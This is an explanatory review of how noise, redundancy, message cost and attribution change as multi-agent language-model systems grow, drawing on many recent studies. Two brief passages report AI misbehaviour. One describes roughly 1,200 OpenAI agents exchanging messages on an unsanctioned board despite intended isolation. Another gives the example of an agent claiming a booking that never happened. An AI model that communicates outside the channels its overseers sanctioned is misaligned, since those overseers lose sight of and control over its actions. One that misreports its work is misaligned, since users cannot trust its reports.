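# Noise, redundancy and attribution in growing populations of language-model agents

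## What changes when a few agents become many?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a task in steps, using tools or sending messages. The model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. The agent runs the model in a loop, so that one reply can open a file, run a test or write to another agent, and the result feeds into the next reply. A multi-agent system puts two or more agents in a shared environment. Developers build these systems to review software, search the web, analyse company finances and simulate social life, with anywhere from two agents to a million or more.

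As the number of agents grows, it gets harder to pick out the useful messages and to work out which agent or message caused an outcome. It also becomes less obvious what an evaluator should measure. These problems make one another worse.

### Agents, messages and trajectories

A bare language model answers one prompt and keeps nothing afterwards. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, describe what turns it into an agent: memory, planning, tools, and a repeating cycle of observation, reasoning, action and reflection. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle down formally. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which starts with the task description. The model π picks an action from that history, the environment E returns an observation, and both go onto the end of the history:

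aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by (aₜ, oₜ)

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the system cuts the history when it grows too long. A full log may therefore contain text that was no longer in the agent's context window when the agent acted.

A trajectory, or transcript, is the ordered record of what one agent or one small team read, reasoned, said and did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent can report at the end of its transcript that a flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation.

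A run is one complete execution of a team or population. Model outputs vary between runs, so evaluators repeat runs. Runs are easy to miscount when there are many agents. If a thousand agents work together once, they produce a thousand trajectories but only one run. The trajectories are not independent trials, because the agents may have influenced one another.

A message is text that one agent sends to others. It enters the receiver's history as an observation and shapes the receiver's later actions just as the result of a tool call does. It also carries far less information than the sender's own history. Kim and colleagues describe this as a "coordination tax", because what the group knows has to fit into messages and some of it gets lost. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that deliberately accepts this loss so that less noise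 spreads. Each agent shares a short summary of its work but not its detailed actions and reasoning.

Noise is message content that is wrong, distorted or irrelevant to the agent that receives it. Relevance depends on the recipient, so a note about the database layout can be essential to one agent and noise to another.

### Who can send messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Most designs are variations on four patterns. Isolated agents work alone and send their answers to an aggregator, which joins them or takes a vote. In a star, an orchestrator hands out work and collects the results, and the workers don't message one another directly. In an all-to-all network, every agent can message every other agent. In a sparse network, each agent can message only a few neighbours, so information needs several hops to cross the group.

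The number of one-way links grows differently across these patterns. The counts of ten and a thousand agents exclude the aggregator and the orchestrator.

| Topology | Who can send to whom | Links with 10 agents | Links with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, with aggregator | each agent to the aggregator | 10 | 1,000 |
| Star | orchestrator to each agent, and back | 20 | 2,000 |
| All-to-all | every agent to every other | 90 | 999,000 |
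| Sparse, four neighbours | each agent to four others | 40 | 4,000 |

Real systems mix the patterns. Kim and colleagues include a hybrid, a star whose workers also have some direct links to each other. *GoAgent* (2026) generates topologies automatically from whole groups of agents and filters out unneeded links between the groups.

A topology diagram can also mislead if it shows how control passes between agents but not how information does. In Sander and colleagues' design, each agent can hand over to at most three possible successors, which looks sparse, but every agent reads all the earlier summaries.

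Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that densely linked networks of agents coordinate quickly but spread errors just as quickly, while sparse networks contain errors but slow their correction. The paper is a conceptual taxonomy and reports no experiments, but the argument seems plausible because corrections have to travel over the same links as errors.

### Three sizes, three kinds of evidence

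Papers on "scaling" agent systems can involve very different numbers of agents. The largest configuration that Sander and colleagues test, MAS-L, has seven agents, while *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) works with 1.67 million. It helps to distinguish three sizes.

A team is a group of agents, usually about 2 to 30, working on one task. Researchers can run controlled experiments at this scale. Kim and colleagues, for example, compare 260 configurations while giving every architecture the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The tasks have answers that can be checked, researchers can repeat a run with one agent missing, and one person with enough time can read everything the agents wrote.

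A population is hundreds to millions of agents that can affect one another, with or without a shared task. For populations of hundreds or thousands, much of the evidence comes from simulations with very simple rules. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) have agents play a naming game. Two agents drawn at random each choose a word, both gain points if the words match and lose points if they do not, and each remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large groups without calling the language model at every step, the researchers first record how likely the model is to choose each word given each possible memory, then have simulated agents draw from that table. They checked this shortcut against direct runs of the models, but it works only because the game is small enough to tabulate every possible memory, which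 would be impossible for an agent that writes software.

Incidents are the other source of evidence at this size. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines roughly 1,200 agents at the AI company OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked from those messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run. Unlike a naming game, these records show what agents did in a real computing environment with real tools. But an incident happens once, and investigators cannot replay a whole incident with one agent left out. OpenAI had also intended to isolate these agents from one another, so the actual topology differed from the intended one.

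Platforms and simulations with up to millions of agents represent each one in very little detail. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses fourteen days of public activity on Bluesky, a social network. Its 1,671,587 "agents" are Bluesky's active users, not language models, and each enters the analysis as three numbers, for followers, posts on a topic and replies received. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method can handle a million participants, but it is weak evidence about how a million language-model agents would behave.

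Methods for assigning responsibility can be grouped by population size in a similar way. In that paper's overview, published tests of methods that look for the faulty agent in a failed run cover at most five agents, while tests of methods that rerun the system without some of its agents go up to about a thousand.

Bisconti and colleagues draw the lines differently, distinguishing exchanges among two to five agents, networks of dozens to hundreds, and whole systems by the failures they expect at each level. Wherever the lines are drawn, a finding at one size cannot be assumed to hold at another. Flint and colleagues point out that the vast majority of studies compare a single agent with one group of fixed size, which leaves intermediate and larger sizes untested.

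### Ten reviewers, then a thousand

Software review, a real use of agent teams, shows how the difficulties arise and how they connect. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs in a proposed change, checks their findings to remove false alarms, and assigns more agents to larger changes. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* documents a more thorough version that independently reproduces each finding before reporting it.

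In an invented case without those checks, ten agents, all copies of one model, review the same project and send their findings to an aggregator. The project has three bugs. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding a missing password check and a 10% chance of finding a timing fault. No reviewer finds the third bug, a misused library function, because every copy shares the model's error about how that function works. The code also contains an outdated comment that leads some reviewers to report a bug that does not exist.

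On average, eight of the ten reviewers report the password bug. If the reviewers' chances of finding the timing fault are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The reports about the nonexistent bug are noise. A correct report also becomes noise if somebody shortens it and leaves out that the fault appears only under heavy load.

The repeated password reports are an example of redundancy, which means messages, work or answers that add little to what other agents have already supplied. Kim and colleagues measure it by converting each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the similarity between the lists. *M³Prune* (2026), a method for trimming the links between agents, counts a link as redundant if removing it does not degrade performance on the task. These measures can disagree, since two reports that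 differ only in a line number look nearly identical but may point to separate bugs.

With a thousand reviewers, about 800 report the password bug and about 100 report the timing fault, so the group is now practically certain to find the timing fault, which it was not with ten. It still misses the library bug, as would a million copies. The aggregator receives some 900 true reports that describe only two bugs, plus the false alarms. Because the number of agents overstates how much evidence such a group provides, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the effective number of agents, which is how many of the nominal agents contribute independent evidence.

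People who use AI tools to look for bugs already report many of the same ones. In their guidance on *security bugs*, the Linux kernel maintainers ask reporters to treat any bug found with AI assistance as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, the lead maintainer, on the "enormous duplication" that reaches the project's security list. This can happen without any communication between the researchers. Keeping agents apart likewise stops them from copying one another, but they can still produce the same findings because they remain similar.

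Redundancy then makes attribution harder. Attribution means assigning an outcome, or shares of it, to particular agents, steps or messages. In its causal form, it compares the actual outcome with what would have happened without the agent or message in question. If any one of the eight reviewers who reported the password bug were removed, the other seven would still report it, masking the effect of the missing reviewer. Each of the eight is therefore dispensable by this test, and also by the *M³Prune* definition, but if all eight were removed, the bug would go unreported.

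The timing fault shows how masking increases with the number of reviewers. With ten reviewers, there is a 39% chance that exactly one finds the fault (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹), in which case removing that reviewer would change the result. With a thousand, the chance of a lone finder is around 1 in 10⁴⁴, so removing any one reviewer would almost certainly change nothing, even though the reviewers together found the fault. Uncovering the masked effects would require removing reviewers in groups. Ten reviewers can form 1,023 groups, and a thousand can form about 10³⁰¹.

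So far the reviewers have worked alone. If they can communicate, a false alarm from one can reach a second, who repeats it more firmly, and then forty more. Some of the forty would have misread the outdated comment even if they hadn't heard the alarm. Qi and colleagues describe how errors that pass through successive rounds hide the original cause, and Bisconti and colleagues add that redundant messages obscure who influenced whom. Tracing the alarm back to its first sender shows who raised it and when, but not whether it would have spread without that sender.

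*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) defines the unit of evaluation as a single output for a plain model, the whole trajectory for an agent, and the joint trajectory of all agents, together with their messages, for a multi-agent system. At twenty minutes per transcript, a person can read the joint trajectory of ten reviewers in an afternoon. A thousand transcripts would take 333 hours, more than eight working weeks, and the reader still could not say which reviewer made the difference, because no reviewer made it alone.

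An evaluator who can't determine which agents influenced which can still use a population-level measure, a number computed over all agents or over many runs. For the reviewers, it could be the number of distinct real bugs found, the share of reports that are false, or how much either varies when the whole review is run again. These measures are enough to decide whether a thousand reviewers are worth paying for, but they can also be misleading. Eight hundred of the thousand reviewers agree about the password bug, and if the outdated comment were a little more convincing, eight hundred might agree about a bug that does not exist. The rate of agreement would be 80% in both cases, and somebody would have to read the code, or at least a few of the transcripts, to tell them apart.

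## What does each added agent cost in messages, and when does it stop paying?

Each agent that joins a team does some work and adds to what the others have to read. How much reading it adds depends on the team's communication topology.

### Counting messages

In an all-to-all group of n agents, each agent can exchange messages with n − 1 others. Counting every pair once gives

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

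so ten times as many agents make about a hundred times as many pairs. In a star, the number of pairs grows only in line with the number of workers.

This determines how much each agent has to read. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Suppose that in each round, every agent sends one 200-token message to all the others, and three of the messages it receives matter to its work.

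| Agents | Pairs | Tokens each agent reads per round | Tokens the whole group reads per round | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 33% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 19,800 | 1.98 million | 3% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 199,800 | 199.8 million | 0.3% |

The agent needs the same three messages in every row, and everything else it reads is noise. If earlier messages stay in the history, the load also grows each round. By the seventh round, each of the 100 agents would have 138,600 tokens of other agents' messages to read, more than a 128,000-token context window can hold.

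These figures apply only if agents use every link, which they may not do in practice. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for a computing task among 2 to 100 agents and let the agents decide whom to contact. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the number of messages per possible link fell from 2.80 in teams of two to 0.14 in teams of 100. Multiplying by the number of links gives about 14 messages sent per agent in teams of both 20 and 100, so total traffic grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not its square. The drawback was that many agents answered before they had the data they needed. In one run, an agent contacted only 28 of the 100 agents before submitting an answer of 208, when the correct answer was 114.

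### Teams on a fixed budget

A bigger team usually has more computing power, which makes it hard to tell what the teamwork contributes. Kim and colleagues, of Google and MIT, controlled for this by giving teams and single agents the same total budget, so each team member gets less than a single agent does. Their 260 configurations cover a single agent, isolated agents, a star, an all-to-all network and a hybrid. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, although one model was no longer available for two of them.

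The study measures overhead in turns, the steps in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Isolated agents averaged 11.4 (58% more), an all-to-all team 26.1 (263% more), a star 27.7 (285% more) and a hybrid 44.3 (515% more). These percentages can't measure message exchanges, as the paper describes them in one place, because isolated agents exchange no messages and still have an overhead of 58%. The all-to-all team sent 0.41 messages per turn, the star 0.39 and the hybrid 0.24. Multiplying by the number of turns gives about 11 messages per task for all three, so the hybrid takes more turns than the other two but sends about the same number of messages. With about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, a single agent can use about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team only 108.

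Whether a team is worth this overhead depends heavily on the task. The table shows how the success rates of two of the four team designs differed from the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Star | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
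| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The gain of 80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all team designs and benchmarks, the change is −0.3%.

The run logs help explain the extremes. In the finance tasks, one agent can read the news about a company while a second goes through its filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigns one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone can already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work is necessary, and the messages among the three use up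 tokens that the team needs for reasoning.

Redundancy, measured as the average cosine similarity of the agents' outputs, was 0.50 in the all-to-all teams, 0.48 among isolated agents, 0.46 in the hybrids and 0.41 in the stars. Agents that never communicated produced outputs almost as similar as those of agents that talked to everyone. Elsewhere the paper defines redundancy as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performs, which differs because two agents can work on the same subtask and reach different answers.

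The paper also measures "error amplification" in two ways that give very different values. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and comes to about 1.1 to 1.3. On the first four benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and isolated agents 63.0%, a factor of 1.18. The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the run logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and ranges from 4.4 for the star to 17.2 for isolated agents. In Google's summary of an earlier version, Kim and colleagues describe these larger figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, as that description might suggest, because a single agent already fails more than half the time. The star has the lowest trace-level amplification, as one would expect if its orchestrator catches mistakes,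 but in the study's statistical model this measure has no significant effect of its own on success.

That model predicts the success rate from properties of the task, the language model and the team. It accounts for 37% of the variation in held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only model capability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, messages, redundancy and errors add little. The earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported 0.513. The current model is better at ranking architectures than at predicting success rates. It picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, though these come from benchmarks that were also used to fit it.

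Kim and colleagues' main practical rule is that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a team can only improve on what a single agent gets wrong. However, the term for this effect is significant in the plain analysis (p = 0.004) but not after accounting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. There are also exceptions to the rule. Single-agent success is below the threshold on Terminal-Bench, where the star team still lost 19%, and well above it on Workbench, where the all-to-all team gained 5.6%. The benefit of adding agents seems to depend more on how well the work divides than on how hard it is.

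### From a few agents to twenty

The main comparison uses no more than four agents at a time. From its averages, Kim and colleagues fit a curve for the number of turns T:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

Doubling the team roughly triples the turns. The curve gives 157 turns for ten agents, which at the same budget would leave about 31 tokens per turn, or a sentence or two. This is an extrapolation from very few points. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, but this doesn't fit well with their own test of larger teams. When they tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in an all-to-all team, and showed diminishing returns beyond five in a star arrangement.

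Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, increased the team one agent at a time, from one to eight, with copies of a single model. The agents speak in turn for three rounds, and each reads everything that anyone has said so far. The first agent then gives the final answer. With n agents there are 3n messages, and the sender of each one has read all the earlier ones, so the team reads

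3n(3n − 1)/2

messages in total. Two agents read 15 messages between them and eight agents read 276, which is 18 times the reading for four times the agents. This is the quadratic token cost that the study reports.

In many of the tests with large models, accuracy rose with the first few agents and then fell. Small models mostly got worse with every added agent. Models often handle long texts badly, so the researchers checked whether longer conversations alone caused the decline by padding all conversations to the same length with neutral filler. The pattern remained. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra was 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. In an all-to-all debate with Llama 3.1-70B, accuracy was 75% with four and five agents and 50% with six.

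The evidence for the exact shape of the curve is thin. Each point is based on 51 answers, three for each of 17 questions, and the difference between four and eight agents in the padded test is only four answers. The researchers also claim the inverted U only for models that match their single-agent score at two or more team sizes, which excludes steady decline by definition. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found a different pattern when it tested teams with long-term memory on 16 research tasks. It compared one, three, five and seven agents, and larger teams generally did better, although three agents beat five with one of the models. The cost rose with every increase in team size.

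Adding agents can lower a team's score even when they send no messages. In *COOP²* (2026), agents gather resources in a simulated environment. Without communication, GPT-5.4's score fell from 809 to 691 when the team grew from three agents to six, because the agents competed for the same resources. In most settings with an orchestrator or a chain of agents, the larger team exchanged nearly twice as many messages.

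In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) simulate agents that lose nothing by helping each other. Each agent has two open tasks at a time and needs four pieces of information for each task, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can send requests and replies without penalty, and their instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. The main experiment runs ten agents for 20 rounds, and a further test uses 20 agents.

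When the number of agents doubled, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 292.6 tasks instead of 161.0, an increase of 82%. Messages per task rose from 3.1 to 4.3, so the group sent about two and a half times as many messages in total. A scripted policy that always asks, shares and submits correctly also needed more messages per task with 20 agents (11.5 instead of 7.7), so the setting itself accounts for at least part of the increase.

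The paper's most striking comparison is misleading. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency", the share of tasks submitted among those the agents could complete, fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. But 73.2% is exactly 292.6 divided by 400, the approximate number of tasks that 20 agents could complete with perfect cooperation. The same calculation for ten agents gives 80.5%, so the comparable drop is about seven percentage points. By this measure, six of the eight models did worse in the larger group and two did slightly better. DeepSeek-R1 fell the most, from 42% to 20%, because 20 agents completed no more tasks than ten had, although its results varied widely between runs.

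Doubling the team therefore usually increased total output but reduced output per agent. In *Silo-Bench*, the amount of data grows with the team, so Liu and colleagues compare each team with a single agent that has all of the data. With GPT-OSS-120B on simple tasks such as finding a maximum, teams of two lost 15% of the single agent's success rate and teams of 100 lost half. On harder tasks such as sorting, where every agent needs data from every other, teams of two lost 49% and teams of 50 or more never succeeded.

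### Why other studies find that more agents keep helping

Kim and colleagues contrast their findings with *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), which reported that performance rises with the number of agents. Its method asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer, so each "agent" is little more than one attempt. The attempts need no messages, and none of them changes the problem for the others. Voting removes many errors if the right answers agree and the wrong ones are scattered, but it works less well when the attempts share the same mistakes.

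Searching the web or editing files differs from answering short questions because each action changes what an agent sees next, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. Agents also have to keep track of what the others have done. Each extra vote adds computing power, while Kim and colleagues hold the total fixed. Their isolated agents don't vote, and the aggregator joins the answers without comparing them, so the poor results of these agents are not evidence against voting on short questions.

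Qian and colleagues' *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' result, because its more than a thousand agents do exchange messages. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the agents form a network with one-way links and no loops, and information passes only locally, so no agent has to read everything. Performance follows a logistic curve as agents are added, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues chose a design in which every agent reads everything, and Qian and colleagues avoided one.

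The importance of the task also has a counterpart in parallel computing. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents run into the limits of Amdahl's law. If n agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, the team can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as a single agent. When 90% of the work is divisible, ten agents are up to 5.3 times as fast and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can exceed ten. When half is divisible, the limit is two. The law concerns speed, not quality, and leaves out the cost of messages, so it is optimistic. Still, it shows why a stack of company filings can occupy many agents and a three-step recipe cannot.

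### Fewer links and shorter messages

The usual remedy for too much message traffic is to arrange the agents in a star, with an orchestrator at the centre. Workers read only what the orchestrator sends them, and the orchestrator can check their results before passing them on. But workers can't correct one another directly, and everything depends on the orchestrator. In *Silo-Bench*, agents sometimes made one agent a hub without being told to. Liu and colleagues found that this helped on simple tasks and hurt on the hardest ones, where the hub had too much data to process. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes a "Surgical Team Model" for web development, which keeps specialised agents working in parallel but restricts how they interact.

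*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives the limit of a star as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of workers, m is the length of a message, and W is the hub's context window. With 200-token messages and a 128,000-token window, the hub can read messages from at most 640 workers, which fills the window. A tree avoids this limit by combining messages in stages. In groups of ten, 1,000 workers need 111 aggregators in three layers, and each aggregator reads only 2,000 tokens.

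Every layer of a tree can lose information. Liu, Kong and Pei model this loss for a yes-or-no question that each aggregator settles by majority vote. They measure a message's reliability with a number γ, which is 1 if the vote always arrives intact and 0 if what arrives is random. For groups of three with independent errors, each layer multiplies a small advantage over guessing by about 1.5γ. The advantage therefore grows from layer to layer if γ is above two thirds and shrinks if γ is below it, until the answer at the top of a deep tree is no better than a coin toss. Shared errors raise this threshold. The researchers tested the theory in synthetic simulations, not with language models.

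Sparse networks reduce how much each agent reads but slow the spread of information. If each of 1,000 agents sends to four neighbours and hears from four, it reads 800 tokens per round, compared with 199,800 if every agent messages every other. News then takes at least five rounds to reach everyone, even if no two agents pass it to the same neighbour.

Developers can also keep the links and send less over them. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) replaces free-form messages with a structured format and reports 38.7% fewer tokens on average, with equal or better results. Developers can also forward only messages with new content. S²-MAD, which does this, cut the number of tokens used in debates by up to 94.5% with little loss of accuracy, according to *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025). Either the format or the filter may leave out something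 a later agent needs.

Pruning removes links or whole agents from an existing team. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing about a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents saved 25% of the tokens and raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7%. Removing 40% of the agents saved 43% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy to 88.7%, mainly because of a 6.5-point drop on a programming benchmark. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found that pruning alone saved little in debates, so it also truncated the agents' messages in the early rounds. Under one such limit, the pruned debate reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the full debate, at a lower cost.

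Results like these may depend heavily on the starting point. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five published pruning methods under identical conditions, with six agents and small models, and compared each with random pruning of the same extent. On average, the methods lowered accuracy by 0.77 points and random pruning lowered it by 0.44. One failure dominates the methods' average. GPTSwarm removed a few links at a bottleneck in a chain of agents, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 86 points. The other four methods gained 0.2 points on average, while matching random pruning lost 0.5. This advantage is small, given that repeated runs on one of the benchmarks differed by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

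Some pruned teams use more tokens than the originals. AgentPrune removes links but adds a final agent that reads the output of all the others, and on the mathematics problems this raised the star's token use by about a quarter. Counting only the tokens that pass along the links would miss most of that increase, because it leaves out much of what the added agent reads.

Zhang and colleagues also ran each task with a single agent. On the mathematics problems, the unpruned star solved 94.6% and the single agent 89.8%, but the star used roughly 170 times as many tokens. On a set of recent programming problems, both solved exactly half, and the star used about 17,400 tokens per problem to the single agent's 570. Even if pruning cut that total by 90%, the star would still use about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

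## How do messages between agents lose or distort information?

Shorter messages save tokens, but the agents that read them can't use what the sender left out. Suppose one of the ten code reviewers finds that a fault appears only under heavy load. The reviewer may not mention this condition (omission). An agent that passes the report on may change "under heavy load" to "on every request" (alteration). Or the aggregator may receive the full report but overlook the condition among dozens of other reports (failure to use). In each case the final summary is wrong, and readers can't tell from it which of these happened.

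Some omission is unavoidable when agents communicate in text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which compares text with direct exchange of models' internal states, estimates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits. The internal state from which the model picks that token has 1,000 to 10,000 times that capacity, though much of the state may be irrelevant to the receiver.

### One fact and ten relays

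Suppose agents pass a yes/no fact along a chain, and each relay reverses it with probability ε. The fact is correct after k relays if it was correct before and the last relay kept it, or if it was wrong and the last relay happened to reverse it:

pₖ = pₖ₋₁(1 − ε) + (1 − pₖ₋₁)ε

Each relay therefore multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε, which gives

pₖ = (1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵏ) / 2

With ε = 0.05, the fact is correct 95% of the time after one relay, 80% after five, 67% after ten and 56% after twenty. After ten relays, it carries only about 0.09 bits of the original one bit of information.

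The formula's estimate is slightly high because it counts a message as correct when two reversals cancel out. The chance that none of the ten relays makes a mistake is 60% (0.95¹⁰). This is the better estimate for a name or a number, because a second mistake rarely restores the original.

### Why no later agent can restore what is missing

An agent whose only source is a message can't distinguish between situations that would have produced the same message. An agent that reads "there is a timing fault" can guess that the fault depends on load, but it would make the same guess if the fault didn't depend on load. This is the idea behind the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a message written using only an earlier message can't contain more information about the original fact than the earlier message did.

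The agent can recover the missing condition if it can run the test again, open the code, ask the reviewer or use some other source. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to teams and conclude that messages can't contain more information than the original context. Messages can still help when a single agent uses that context badly, because a few relevant facts are easier to work from than a long, cluttered text. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument against teams assumes equal reasoning budgets and a single agent that reasons well over long contexts. Teams can exceed the limit if their members have separate contexts or outside tools.

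Extra copies of a message don't make it more reliable if they all come from the same relayed version. Suppose 101 agents receive exact copies of a message that has been through ten relays. All 101 agree, but they are right 67% of the time, the same as a single agent. If 101 separate chains of ten relays had each started from the original fact and made independent errors, the group would look less convincing because about a third of the final agents would disagree with the rest, but the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

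### What language models keep

Real relays don't lose facts at a fixed rate. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent briefs of twelve facts through six relays and told each one to pass on everything. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. Most of its small loss occurred when the first relay put the brief into the required format. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept 61% to 82%. When it had to use a fixed set of headings, it lost about 20% of the facts at the first relay but fewer than five percentage points over the next five. In free prose, it lost almost 22 points over those five relays.

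Zeng also replaced a name with a false one after the third relay of the small model's chains. The false name survived through the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. No relay could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief implied the right name. The true name survived about as often in unaltered versions of the same chains. The false name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, so the error persisted without the amplification that Kim and colleagues measure.

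In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found much heavier losses when they passed a 195-word news article through 100 relays of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling the model to share "the important parts". On average, the final message was about 50 words long and kept 8.8 of the 26 details. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which the messages changed little. The name of the city always survived, while hedges and quotations disappeared within a few relays. Asking a final agent to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

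In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to absolutely certain, along a chain of agents. The gap between the most cautious and most certain versions shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, as both moved toward the middle. An agent at the end of the chain could therefore barely tell how certain the original author had been.

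The relays' instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling relays to copy "as accurately as possible" can inflate measured fidelity, and Zeng's relays were given a similar instruction. Agents that summarise or act on what they receive may lose much more. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

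### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use small artificial tasks to distinguish information the sender omits from information the receiver fails to use. They can calculate the best possible prediction for these tasks. They examine whether a type of message can carry the necessary information, whether the sender selects the right evidence, and whether the receiver uses it correctly. In the tests where agents exchange facts, a program copies the selected facts exactly, which rules out alteration.

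In the simplest task, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each agent reports only its own probability that the two match, both report 50%, whatever they have seen. These reports are accurate and useless, while naming the two connectors would settle the question. The reporting loss measures this difference:

Δ = R*(reports) − R*(evidence)

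R* is the lowest expected log loss any reader could achieve. Log loss penalizes a prediction more the less probability it gave to what actually happened. For the connectors, Δ is log 2 (about 0.69 nats), or one bit, which is the whole answer. This loss comes from the type of message, so a better model can't avoid it.

Probability reports are enough to calculate the correct combined probability if the agents' private observations are independent given the true state and the shared evidence. Suppose a shared inspection puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1, and three agents each have a 70% reliable sensor that indicates a fault. Each agent multiplies the odds by 7/3 and reports 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1. With this correction,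 the reports of both Qwen models in the study yielded the exact probability in all 32 cases.

The table shows the larger tasks, in which Qwen3.5-27B reads the facts. "Specifications" refers to connector, capacity and temperature. In the lookup task, one agent holds a table of yes/no entries and another knows which entry matters.

| Task | What the agents send | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product fit the order? | Probabilities | 44 of 60 |
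| Does the product fit the order? | Specifications | 60 of 60 |
| Lookup, 16 or 64 entries | As many entries as fit in 64 tokens | 74 of 100 |
| Lookup, 16 or 64 entries | The question first, then the chosen entry | 100 of 100 |
| Lookup, 1,024 entries | The whole table, with 4,096 tokens for reasoning | 22 of 25 |
| Lookup, 1,024 entries | The whole table, with 32,768 tokens for reasoning | 25 of 25 |

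Answering "no" every time would do about as well as the score of 44, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations don't fit under the task's rules. The model's probabilities were exact, so the errors came from the type of message. In a separate test with nine levels of reporting loss, the measured penalty differed from the calculated one by at most 0.020. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more, because it misjudged probabilities and made mistakes even when it had all the evidence.

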